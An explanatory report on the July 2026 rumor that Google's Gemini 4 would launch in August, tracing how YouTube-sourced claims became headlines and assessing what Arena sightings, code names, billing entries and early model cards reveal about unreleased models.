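# The July 2026 report of a Gemini 4 leak and an August launch

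## The report and the state of Google's Gemini models in July 2026

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, AI systems that take in text, pictures, sound or video and write text in reply. Google runs its chatbot and parts of its search engine on Gemini, and sells other companies access to the models. On 29 July 2026 the technology website Geeky Gadgets reported that the next generation, Gemini 4, would launch in August. No Gemini 4 model came out that month. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) opens with a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the company unveiled Gemini 4 Argon only on 30 September, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

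### The claims

Julian Horsey (2026), in *Leaked Gemini 4 Launch Targets August 2026 to Rival ChatGPT*, made six claims that later events could bear out or refute:

1. Gemini 4 has a "multi-trillion parameter" architecture, which would make it a very large model.
2. It uses "selective activation", a mechanism that adjusts how much computing the model spends while it answers.
3. Google is already testing it in the Gemini app and on Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, sometimes including unreleased ones.
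4. In these tests it does well at building realistic 3D environments and at drawing scalable vector graphics (SVG), pictures that a model produces by writing code.
5. Its reasoning still falls short of GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
6. Google will launch it in August 2026.

August appears in the headline and in the page's short description for search engines, where it is a "rumored" window. Horsey's list of key points, near the top of the article, mentions only an "anticipated release in 2026". Horsey credited his material to World of AI, a YouTube channel.

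Other parts of the article are too vague to check, or would not be news if true. For example, Horsey wrote that Gemini 4 would handle text, images and "potentially audio or video", but Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sale since May, already accepted all four, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### From pre-training to a finished model

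A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. People usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has. "Multi-trillion" means at least two trillion parameters.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, changes the parameters from random values to useful ones. Engineers feed the network very large amounts of data, cut into tokens. Sundar Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, defined tokens in *I/O 2026* as the basic units of data that the models process. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program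 then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but tends to continue a text when the user wants an answer. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into a usable assistant or agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). Staff train it on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A company can repeat post-training on the same base model and get a better product each time without paying for a new pre-training run, though the quality of the base model limits how much the product can improve.

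Throughout both stages, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can try out while training continues. Someone who finds an unreleased model on a public website has therefore seen one checkpoint, which may differ a good deal from the version that goes on sale.

Developers compare versions using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Google often cites one called DeepSWE in its announcements. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) explains that DeepSWE tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change in an existing program. Google reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on it and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37%.

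In the generations from Gemini 1.5 to 3.x, Google used the name Pro for the larger model and Flash for the smaller, cheaper one. Flash-Lite is cheaper still: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, against $1.50 and $7.50 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to AllMind's unofficial transcript of a 22 July conference call, Pichai told investors that Google offers this range because it wants to be on the whole "Pareto frontier", meaning that no competitor should have a better model at any given price. He said in May that developers use Flash as their "daily driver" and go to Pro for deep reasoning. When people asked that summer where Google's flagship was, they meant a Pro model.

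### The missing flagship

Google opened the 3.5 generation with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Pichai told the audience that Google was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and that it "will be coming next month". Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, made the same promise. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, noticed that Pichai mentioned Pro only in passing and that the audience did not much like the wait.

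Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Flash was better on almost all benchmarks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was probably the best model available at its speed, but saw no sign that users who didn't need the speed would prefer it to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.7. DeepLearning.AI's article likewise put it behind the leading models in overall intelligence, knowledge and coding, which left 3.5 Pro to close the gap.

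Google had not released 3.5 Pro by the end of June. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule, in a story Babu summarized for Reuters. This presumably refers to an internal schedule, since the model was then only a little over two weeks past the publicly promised date. Google was trying to improve the model, especially at coding. It had updated Gemini's training data in late June, but the results fell short of expectations. Ten current and former employees told Bloomberg that engineers and managers were worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing better models.

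There are two accounts of what went wrong. Li, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, inferred from Bloomberg's dates that development "saw a reset" between the conference and the end of June. Horsey attributed the delay to a switch to a "Rev 25 base model" in the middle of the project. In both accounts, Google changed something fundamental at a late stage, but the changes differ. New data can go into post-training alone, while a new base model requires post-training to begin again. Google's launch posts of May and July do not mention a Rev 25, so this part of Horsey's article rests on unofficial information.

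On 21 July Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It also announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws in software, and reserved it for governments and trusted partners. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on one independent set of tests and scored 83.0%, up from 78.4%, on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for operating a computer. The post gives no release date for 3.5 Pro. Partners were testing it, and Google planned to release it broadly "as soon as it's ready", which it hoped would be soon. It was still not out in early September, when Shao counted four Flash models since May and found 3.5 Pro on Google's website under "coming soon".

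Computing power is part of the explanation. Shao cited people who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Flash model takes less of it to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once, while every change to a Pro model uses more of a scarce supply. The *Journal* also reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If that is right, each better Flash made Google's problem with Pro worse by raising the standard a Pro model had to meet before anyone would pay extra for it. Demand also favored Flash. Customers were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models by July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and Pichai called Flash the "workhorse" of the range.

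Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the Bloomberg story, and by midday on 21 July they were down nearly 6% since the previous Thursday, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Sophia and Cai, in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, described investors as increasingly uneasy about the delay. Google's competitor OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 in the week before the Bloomberg story. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) attributed the late releases partly to poor morale, based on half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. On Google's developer forum, someone started a thread titled *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, and one user guessed in reply that it would probably arrive within two weeks.

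Technology websites therefore had a ready audience for release dates, and Geeky Gadgets had been publishing articles about them. Horsey's page links to earlier articles on the same site, including "Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro to July 17 to Upgrade Math" and "Stopgap Gemini 3.6 Flash May Launch During Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay". Gemini 3.6 Flash did launch, but 3.5 Pro was still in testing when 17 July passed.

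### What Google had said about Gemini 4

Google first mentioned Gemini 4 in the post of 21 July, two sentences after saying that 3.5 Pro was not ready. It said it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4, and was "excited by the progress". The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* interpreted this as damage control. The timing makes that interpretation plausible, but the announcement could still be true even if Google made it for public-relations reasons.

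Pichai repeated the announcement the next day on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, where executives present results and take questions from financial analysts. Google's edited text of the opening remarks, Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, adds little to the post, but the answers to the analysts were more informative. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier, meaning level with the most capable models in the world. Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding, and then said, "For the next generation of frontier, you're going to need much larger base models." He said Google was now training Gemini 4 and would need it "as a larger base model" to compete at that level. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* quotes the central passage in nearly the same words as the AllMind transcript, so there is little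 doubt that he said it.

This was an unusually frank thing to tell investors. It amounts to admitting that more post-training on the existing base models would not be enough to catch up, and The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* interprets it the same way. It also made the widely awaited 3.5 Pro look like an interim model.

When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked about speed, Pichai said that Google planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence" while it was building Gemini 4. In context he was talking mainly about further versions of Flash, and 9to5Google reported the remark under that heading, so it does not imply that Gemini 4 was about a month away. He also said that Google wanted to compete "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out", and that much of its computing power was going into the effort. These comments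 suggest that the release was more than a few weeks away.

By 29 July, Google had confirmed that Gemini 4 existed and that its base model would be larger than earlier ones. This broadly fits Horsey's first claim, though Google had not given a parameter count or mentioned selective activation. Google had named 3.5 Pro as the model in testing and had not announced any test of Gemini 4. A company spokesperson told Reuters in mid-July that partners were also trying "other models". These could have included an early Gemini 4 checkpoint, but the statement is not evidence that they did.

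Google had given no launch date, and what it had disclosed made an August launch seem unlikely. It would have had 41 days, from the post of 21 July to the end of August, to finish pre-training, carry out post-training and test the model. Gemini 3.5 Pro, a smaller undertaking, was in use inside the company on 19 May and still in testing with partners 63 days later, on 21 July. However, Google did not disclose when the pre-training run had begun, so it may have been well along by the time of the announcement, and Pichai was already talking of progress he could see internally. He had also said at I/O that Google's newest chips, together with software that spreads one training run over several sites, made it possible to train larger models "in weeks rather than months". An August launch was therefore not impossible, but nearly everything would have had to go right, and Google had just missed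 its date for an easier model. 9to5Google expected Gemini 4 in November or December, based on the timing of earlier Gemini releases.

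## How a video's claims became a news headline

Google's statements gave little reason to expect Gemini 4 in August, so the month must have come from somewhere else. Geeky Gadgets attributed it to a leak in its headline. Technology sites use "leak" for at least four kinds of information, some of which are much better evidence for a launch date than others.

### What people call a leak

Horsey cited no leaked document when he described the new model. A leak, in the strict sense, is a document or other record that someone passes out of a company without permission, such as a slide, a memo or a file that names a new product. Other people can check its wording and date, and sometimes whether it is genuine. A leaked schedule listing Gemini 4 would have been good evidence that Google was planning an August launch.

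Many of that summer's Gemini "leaks" were sightings, in which someone outside Google came across an unreleased model, gave it a task and posted the result. *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家 ("IT Home"), describes one. In July an X user called Harshith found Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena. The model disappeared after 30 minutes, and Harshith had time for only one test, an SVG drawing. If the tester has identified the model correctly, a sighting like this is some evidence of how well it draws, but it doesn't include a launch date. At most, it supports a guess that a company testing a model in public will release it soon.

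Journalists also get information from people inside a company, who may know its plans. In June, sources told Business Insider that Google had postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro to July to collect more feedback from early testers, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). Google did not release the model in July. The sources may still have been right, because they were describing a target that Google could miss.

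The last kind is a statement by the company itself. These can also prove wrong, as Pichai's promise in May that 3.5 Pro would come "next month" did, but there is no doubt that Google made the promise.

Horsey's article of 29 July describes tests on 3D environments and SVG drawings. Such tests can show what a model produces but not when it will be released, so the August date must have come from a document, an insider, a company statement or a guess.

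### From the video to the headline

Horsey credited World of AI in a sentence about Gemini 4 building on lessons from Gemini 3.5 Pro, but not for the August date. He also embedded one of the channel's videos. August is missing from the article's key points and from the page title shown on browser tabs, "Google Gemini 4 Rumors: What to Expect from the New AI". It appears in the headline and the search description, without any grounds for it. World of AI may have had a source for August, or may have guessed.

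Other articles on the site also pair a firm headline with a more cautious tab title. *Google Reportedly Cancels Gemini 3.5 Pro for Gemini 4 Pivot* (Horsey, 2026) has the tab title "Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Cancellation Rumors Explained". *Google Confirms Gemini 4 Replaces Gemini 3.5 Pro Entirely* (Horsey, 2026) has the tab title "Google Gemini 4 Leaks Point to Multimodal Upgrades". The pages supply social networks with the headline rather than the tab title, so the firmer version spreads.

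Misspelled names are good evidence that the site makes these articles from the spoken words of videos. In the cancellation story, Google DeepMind's new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is "Cory", and the competing models Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.5 are "Museark 1.2" and "Gro 4.5". The "Entirely" story has "Deep Sway" for the benchmark DeepSWE and "GBT 5.6 Soul" for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistakes like these come from software that transcribes speech, not from people copying a written source. Horsey got Kavukcuoglu's name right three days before the "Cory" article, so he already knew it.

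The site's account of events also changed with the channel it followed. *Google Reportedly Pivots to Gemini 4 Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Flaws* (Horsey, 2026), published on 27 July, relied on the channel Universe of AI and treated Gemini 3.6 Flash as already released and disappointing. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delays Explained* (Horsey, 2026), published a day later, relied on another channel, AI Master, and listed 3.6 Flash among "upcoming models", although Google had released it a week earlier.

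World of AI may still be right about August, but the article and the video count as one source, since Horsey's text shows no sign of a second one. Geeky Gadgets is fairly open about drawing on World of AI. An older article on the site about Gemini 3.0 Flash ends with "Media Credit: WorldofAI". Just below that is a notice that some articles contain affiliate links, which typically earn a site a commission when readers buy something.

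### The trail of an earlier date

The rumor that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch on 17 July is easier to trace, because Chinese sites picked it up. 快科技's *撞期DS V4 谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro大模型被指17日发布* (2026) reported the date on 5 July, citing only "the latest news". IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that Harshith posted the same date on X the next day. Geeky Gadgets also published it, crediting Universe of AI. 卜's *谷歌要放大招?* then cited Geeky Gadgets on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, whose readers were at least three steps away from whoever first named the date.

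Several outlets reported the same wrong date, probably because they all took it from one source. 快科技 and Geeky Gadgets even gave the same unusual reason for the delay, that Google had given up building on the old Gemini 2.5 Pro and was pre-training a new base model.

That explanation may also be the source of the "Rev 25 base model" in Horsey's article of 29 July. If a transcript turned "2.5" into "Rev 25", the story also reversed between early July, when Google was reportedly leaving the 2.5 base, and the end of the month, when it was reportedly moving to Rev 25. This is a guess, but the site's other transcription errors make it a reasonable one.

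Similar supposed test results were also attributed to different models. 卜 described leaked tests in which Gemini 3.5 Pro was excellent at SVG drawings and web pages but behind its competitors in hard reasoning. On 27 July Horsey linked to an article headed "Gemini 4 Flash Leaks Show Strong SVG Focus but Weak Logic". Two days later, strong drawing and weak reasoning were attributed to Gemini 4. All three descriptions could be accurate, since related models can have the same strengths and weaknesses. People may also have been attributing the same few tests to different models.

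### What Google had confirmed

On 5 August Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to its staff from Pichai and Demis Hassabis about a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. *Google Confirms Gemini 4 Will Replace the Gemini 3.5 Pro* (Horsey, 2026) followed two days later, again based on Universe of AI. The only mention of Gemini 4 in the messages is from Hassabis, who was handing over the daily running of the laboratory and wrote that he was excited about progress on "our new models including Gemini 4". Pichai wrote of "upcoming model releases" without naming any. Neither of them mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro or one model replacing another.

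The opening of Horsey's article is more careful than its headline. He wrote that Google DeepMind had confirmed the development of Gemini 4, which was true and had been public since 21 July. Further down, he introduced the idea of a replacement by describing the company as moving resources away from 3.5 Pro, but the messages contain nothing about that.

On 10 August the site reported that Google had canceled 3.5 Pro. Horsey stated the decision as fact in his first sentence, but further down he wrote that Google had "not issued an official statement" and that the story came from insiders, which is hard to reconcile with his headline from three days earlier.

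This rumor may have begun with a more serious source. On 7 August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) assessed Google DeepMind harshly in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. According to IT之家's 11 August summary of the firm's latest report, Google may have shelved 3.5 Pro internally and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. The report also ranked Google eighth among AI laboratories on an index of model performance, behind the makers of Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.5. Horsey's article garbled both models' names in a passage about Google's falling rank. The claim most likely passed from SemiAnalysis to Universe of AI to Geeky Gadgets, and along the way "may have shelved" became a decision to cancel.

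Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) described 3.5 Pro on 13 August as a promised update that Google had "yet to deliver", while others treated the model as abandoned.

The site used the words "Google Confirms" again on 23 August, this time crediting World of AI. Horsey's section on Gemini 4 in that article discusses "recent leaks" and "rumored features" and contains no confirmation from Google. The news aggregator AInauten reposted the article under the same headline, *Google Confirms Gemini 4 Replaces Gemini 3.5 Pro Entirely*, with a comment that the story rests on unconfirmed leaks, but anyone who only skimmed headlines would have believed that Google had announced the replacement.

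The best of these articles, Horsey's (2026) *Gemini 4 Could Feature a 10-Million-Token Context Window*, appeared the next day and again drew on AI Master. A context window is the amount of material, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Horsey began with Google's confirmation that pre-training was under way. He put the 10-million-token window in a separate section on rumors, wrote that Google had confirmed none of them, and advised readers to be skeptical. He also wrote that Google was testing 3.5 Pro with selected partners, which contradicts the previous day's headline.

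By then, only one week remained for an August launch. Horsey took Google's silence about the design of Gemini 4 as a sign that the model was "still in the early stages of development", and in the next sentence passed on speculation that it could come out "very soon". The early-stage claim fits poorly with that speculation and not at all with his own August headline. Thirty-seven days later, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon.

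The table shows how eight of the site's claims turned out.

| Date (2026) | Claim | Channel credited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Gemini 3.5 Pro will launch on 17 July | Universe of AI | Wrong: partners were still testing it on 21 July |
| 27 July | Google is shifting its focus from 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4 | Universe of AI | Partly right: Gemini 4 was taking much of Google's computing power, but work on 3.5 Pro went on |
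| 28 July | Google delayed 3.5 Pro because it was too weak at coding | AI Master | Right, judging by Bloomberg's reporting |
| 29 July | Gemini 4 will launch in August | World of AI | Wrong: Google unveiled it on 30 September |
| 7 August | Google has confirmed that Gemini 4 will replace 3.5 Pro | Universe of AI | Unsupported: Pichai and Hassabis did not mention 3.5 Pro |
| 10 August | Google has canceled 3.5 Pro | Universe of AI | Unconfirmed: Shao found it listed as "coming soon" in September |
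| 23 August | Google has confirmed that Gemini 4 replaces 3.5 Pro entirely | World of AI | Unsupported: the article contains no such confirmation |
| 24 August | Gemini 4 could have a 10-million-token context window | AI Master | Unconfirmed, as the article made clear |

Both claims with a launch date were wrong. The site was more accurate about problems Google already had, probably because many people inside and outside a company can notice that a model is weak at coding, while few know the launch plan and even they can't be sure it will hold. The site also correctly predicted a stopgap Gemini 3.6 Flash, a claim that is not in the table.

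### Reporting from inside Google

Bloomberg's 16 July story about the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro partly overlaps with Horsey's 28 July article, and the two agree on the main point. But Bloomberg told readers how many employees its account came from and included a reply from Google. Li highlighted another detail, that Google was testing an upgraded Flash model, and 3.6 Flash came out five days after Bloomberg's story.

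The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro, and Shao relayed that report. It is more useful than another rumored date because it explains why the dates kept turning out wrong. If Google was rejecting candidates on quality, even its managers could not have known when one would pass.

Insiders are still a weak source for launch dates. Business Insider's July date for 3.5 Pro was wrong, as was the YouTube channels' date of 17 July, though readers in June had good reason to trust Business Insider. But Business Insider reported what Google was aiming for and why, so its story could be accurate even though the model did not arrive that month. Horsey also used the word "targets" in his headline about an August launch, but he did not identify anyone who knew of such a target.

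The most reliable advance notice of Gemini 4 came from a named source. At a September conference run by the technology news site The Information, Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, said the release was near. The site's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported his statement. He was in charge of developing the model and would have been publicly embarrassed if he had been wrong. Google unveiled Argon before the end of the month.

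## What sightings of an unreleased model can show

Kavukcuoglu had inside knowledge of Gemini 4, so he could judge how close it was to launch. The testers behind Horsey's article of 29 July had at most found a model on a website and inferred that it was Gemini 4. Outsiders have found models this way ahead of several Gemini launches, and what they can learn depends on where they find the model.

| Kind of sighting | Does the model exist? | Public name | Ability | Launch date |
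|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed or disguised entry on Arena | Yes, but its maker may be unclear | No | Rough impression | No |
| Trial version in an app | Probably | No | Rough impression | No |
| Name in an app's code | Only if the name belongs to a model | Sometimes | No | No |
| Billing entry | Yes | Usually | No | Probably soon |
| Teaser from staff | Usually | Sometimes | No | Probably soon |
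| Document published early | Yes | Yes | The company's own measurements | Probably within days |

### Unnamed models on Arena

A company puts an unreleased model on Arena to find out which of its versions people prefer. After a visitor votes for one of two models' answers, the site shows a label for each model. For an unreleased model, the label can be a code name or the name of a different model.

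Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale much like the one for chess players. A model rated *A* should beat a model rated *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. It takes many votes to establish a lead like that, so a tester who sees a mystery model a handful of times learns little about its rank. Over ten votes, the weaker of two models 100 points apart would still win at least half about 27% of the time.

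Sometimes a sighting doesn't even show which company made the model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, discussed an arena model called "Ajax" that could have been Apple's or Google's, since developers don't have to identify themselves in blind tests. Asking the model doesn't help much, because language models often get their own names wrong.

In September 2026, testers noticed an Arena entry labelled "gemini-3.8-flash". This was odd because Google had already released a model of that name at the start of the month. *刚刚，Gemini 4 Pro偷跑上线！碾压Astra和Fable*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reported that testers concluded the entry was "Gemini 4 Pro" under another name. A chart of supposed benchmark scores also circulated, in which the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, office work and operating a computer.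 One researcher claimed to have found that it could take in 10 million tokens. In *Gemini 4 Pro pode ter aparecido disfarçado no benchmark do Google*, Fraga (2026) thought the figures raised doubts.

Google unveiled Argon about ten days later. The testers were probably right that they had been using Google's next flagship, but the accompanying details were much less reliable. Google did not call the model Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found it level with GPT-6 Astra overall, with both models scoring 53 on the testing company's index. 爱范儿's *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026) reported that in October a test version of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, offered Argon with a context window of up to 900,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the rumored figure.

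*Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a more recent case, an Arena entry labeled "gemini-4-carbon-high" that has not been conclusively identified. Google announced a Gemini 4 model called Carbon in October, but some testers think the entry is an unannounced lighter model called Helium because it answers so quickly.

### Trial versions inside an app

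Companies also test models on their own customers. In an A/B test, the company sends some requests to the current model and others to a new one, then compares how users react. The screen may still show the old model's name, so users have to infer the change from the answers.

Users of the Gemini phone app seem to have spotted an unreleased model in November 2025. They noticed that Canvas, a feature for making documents and web pages, had become much better at SVG animations and web design, although the screen still showed "Gemini 2.5 Pro". AndroidSage's *Possible Gemini 3 Rollout* (2025) took this as a quiet introduction of Gemini 3, which Google launched five days later. People were already expecting Gemini 3, so it was the obvious explanation for a sudden improvement.

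The identification was a little off in February 2026. TestingCatalog's *A new Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint spotted in A/B testing* (2026) described a model in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, that was very good at SVG drawings and user interfaces. TestingCatalog, which tracks unreleased software features, added that release plans were uncertain. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 days later, on 19 February. If this was the same model, the testers had noticed a real improvement without knowing which version number Google would give it. The number came from a different sighting. Windows Report's *Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview Detected in Early Testing* described how users found the label "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" on an arena run by Artificial Analysis.

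Some models are sighted but never launched under the same name. Around 5 June 2025, developers saw a model called Kingfall in AI Studio's list for about 20 minutes. In *Accessing Gemini KingFall*, a thread kaisong_hu started on Google's developer forum, a user asked whether anyone could still reach it, and the reply was that Google had never announced it. Kingfall existed and reportedly did very well in early tests, but Google never launched a model with that name.

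### Names in code and billing systems

Before an app can offer a new model, programmers have to add the model's name to the app's code. People who search the code can find the name before the model appears as an option on screen. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was still current, they found "Gemini Beta 3.0 Pro" in the public code of Gemini CLI, a tool that lets programmers use Gemini from a command line. TestingCatalog's *Gemini 3 references found in code* correctly inferred that Google was preparing a new generation and warned that the final name could differ.

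A name found in code may not belong to a model. In May 2026, 9to5Google found "Neon" in the code of the Gemini app for Mac. Gizchina's *Google Prepares New Gemini AI Subscription Tier Codenamed Neon* (2026) explains that the name referred to a subscription plan between Google's $20 and $250 plans. Six months later, Google launched a model called Gemini 4 Neon, but the May code was not evidence of that model. In December, 自由時報 reported that the name "Gemini 4 Ultra" appeared in leaked code. The newspaper did not treat the name as proof of a new flagship because Google already sells a plan called Google AI Ultra.

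The Neon model's name reportedly appeared in Gemini's web app on 16 November, and billing entries appeared on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model that same day, at 21:00 UTC. A billing entry is strong evidence because a company needs one to charge customers for a model and has little reason to create it long before a sale. But it gives very short notice, in this case a matter of hours, compared with two days for the name in the web app.

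A menu option is similar. TestingCatalog found Argon in the test version of Antigravity, with two of its larger context settings marked as using up a customer's allowance 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast as normal. On 10 October, 爱范儿 took this as a sign that Google would open Argon within days. Google had already announced the model and promised wider access, so only the date was in question. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

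### Teasers and early documents

Employees sometimes hint at a launch on social media, often with a single word or a picture. These hints usually mean something is coming soon, but readers have to guess what. Kavukcuoglu's remark at the September conference was more useful because he named Gemini 4.

The strongest sighting is a finished document that a company publishes too early. On 18 November 2025, people found the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on Google's servers a few hours before the launch (Fortune, 2025). A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. This one contained the final name and Google's own benchmark results. Readers could be confident in it because it was on Google's servers, whereas anyone could have made the benchmark chart of September 2026. But companies finish model cards late, so one published early rarely gives more than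 a few days' warning.

### The Krypton case

The name "Krypton" surfaced on X on 8 November 2026. The next day, a tester called Chetaslua compared a version called "krypton-a" with Argon and Carbon. Schock (2026) traced this history in *Leak-Verdacht*, an article for a German smart-home website. The best-known result was an anime-style animated scene, which the model reportedly built entirely from code in response to one request. It took 39 minutes and 16 seconds. The model reportedly took about twice as long as the others and wrote twice as much code, so people guessed that it was larger and more expensive.

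Krypton now looks more like a separate model than another name for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Some accounts concluded that the two were the same after Google launched Hydrogen on 12 November, four days after the name Krypton appeared. The timing fits, and Google does use different names internally. But the code that 自由時報 described in December still lists Krypton as an unreleased model, in the Pro class with Argon, Carbon and Neon, and the newspaper does not put Hydrogen in that group. This isn't conclusive, because an old code name can remain in a program long after a launch.

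The lack of billing evidence was informative. Schock cited CometAPI, which resells access to AI models, as having found no Krypton in Google's model directory or price lists by 12 November, but treated this finding cautiously because CometAPI has a commercial interest. People on X were nevertheless speculating about a launch in late November. Google had not announced a model called Krypton by 6 December.

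### Why a few good drawings prove little

Testers like 3D scenes and SVG drawings because anyone can see at a glance whether they worked. The tasks are also fairly demanding. In September, testers asked the supposed Gemini 4 Pro for a mechanical butterfly in Three.js, a code library for 3D graphics in web browsers. 新智元's *Gemini 4 Pro首测夯爆了！谷歌偷偷杀回第一* (2026) points out that a model has to handle geometry, lighting and movement while keeping a long program consistent, and that a small mistake can leave the screen black. A good butterfly is therefore evidence of some coding skill.

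Sightings are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, because people post their best results. If a model produces a striking scene on one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With hundreds of people trying a new model, a few spectacular pictures are almost certain to appear on X. Google selects examples as well. *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Neon* (Thompson, 2026), on the company's blog, shows a glowing 3D Earth, butterflies and an interactive black hole. This is normal for advertising, but readers can't tell from the post how many attempts failed.

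Even an honest sample is usually too small to show how often a model succeeds. Harshith had time to make only one drawing in July. If a tester makes five drawings and all five are good, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate gets five out of five about once in 20 tries.

Speed also affects what people think of a model. The mystery model made its butterfly in about ten minutes and Fable 5.1 needed about 30, which 新智元 treated as a decisive win. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses an analysis by the blogger micjm of another site where people compare two models blind. Speed influenced the votes there nearly as much as ability did, largely because many people voted before the answers finished. Neon was producing 127 tokens a second and Carbon 46, so Neon had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers.

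The biggest problem is that a model's skill at one task is weak evidence of its skill at another. In November, Argon ranked second on Arena's text leaderboard but eleventh on its agent leaderboard (杨, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 2026). In October, Carbon came first overall on Artificial Analysis' index of nine tests, but it led in only four of them and trailed several competitors at office work (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On the office-work test, Carbon scored 293 points higher than Argon for presentation and 120 points higher for the quality of its analysis. A model's work can therefore look much better even when its analysis has improved less. A developer could also train a model specifically on SVG drawings, knowing that testers will ask for them.

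People can get better evidence without access to a company's internal results. In November, Peter Gostev, Arena's lead researcher, gave several models the same tasks, including a 3D Hagia Sophia and a rooftop running game, and compared how long they took, how much they cost and whether the results were usable. People who use a model for their daily work can also judge it quite well. In October, a Google employee told Business Insider that Carbon's coding was comparable to that of Claude Opus 5.5, but that the comparison needed more testing. Artificial Analysis later scored Carbon at 59 and Opus 5.5 at 62 on its index for coding agents.

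### Which model people tested in July

Horsey wrote that people were testing Gemini 4 in the Gemini app and on Arena, where it is hardest to know which model is answering. Horsey's list of early results includes no label, code name or tester's name. Google had announced the start of Gemini 4's pre-training only eight days earlier, and it had named Gemini 3.5 Pro as the model in testing.

There is a good deal of evidence that testers were seeing 3.5 Pro. Outsiders had been finding versions of it since May, when a user called Lentils posted about a checkpoint code-named Cappuccino. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* (2026) mentions that people had been discussing a Gemini 3.2 only hours before, which shows how quickly the supposed name of an unreleased model can change. Harshith reported finding 3.5 Pro on Arena in July. Since Google was reportedly discarding candidates for 3.5 Pro, several versions may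 have passed through testing that summer, and each could have looked like a new model to Arena users.

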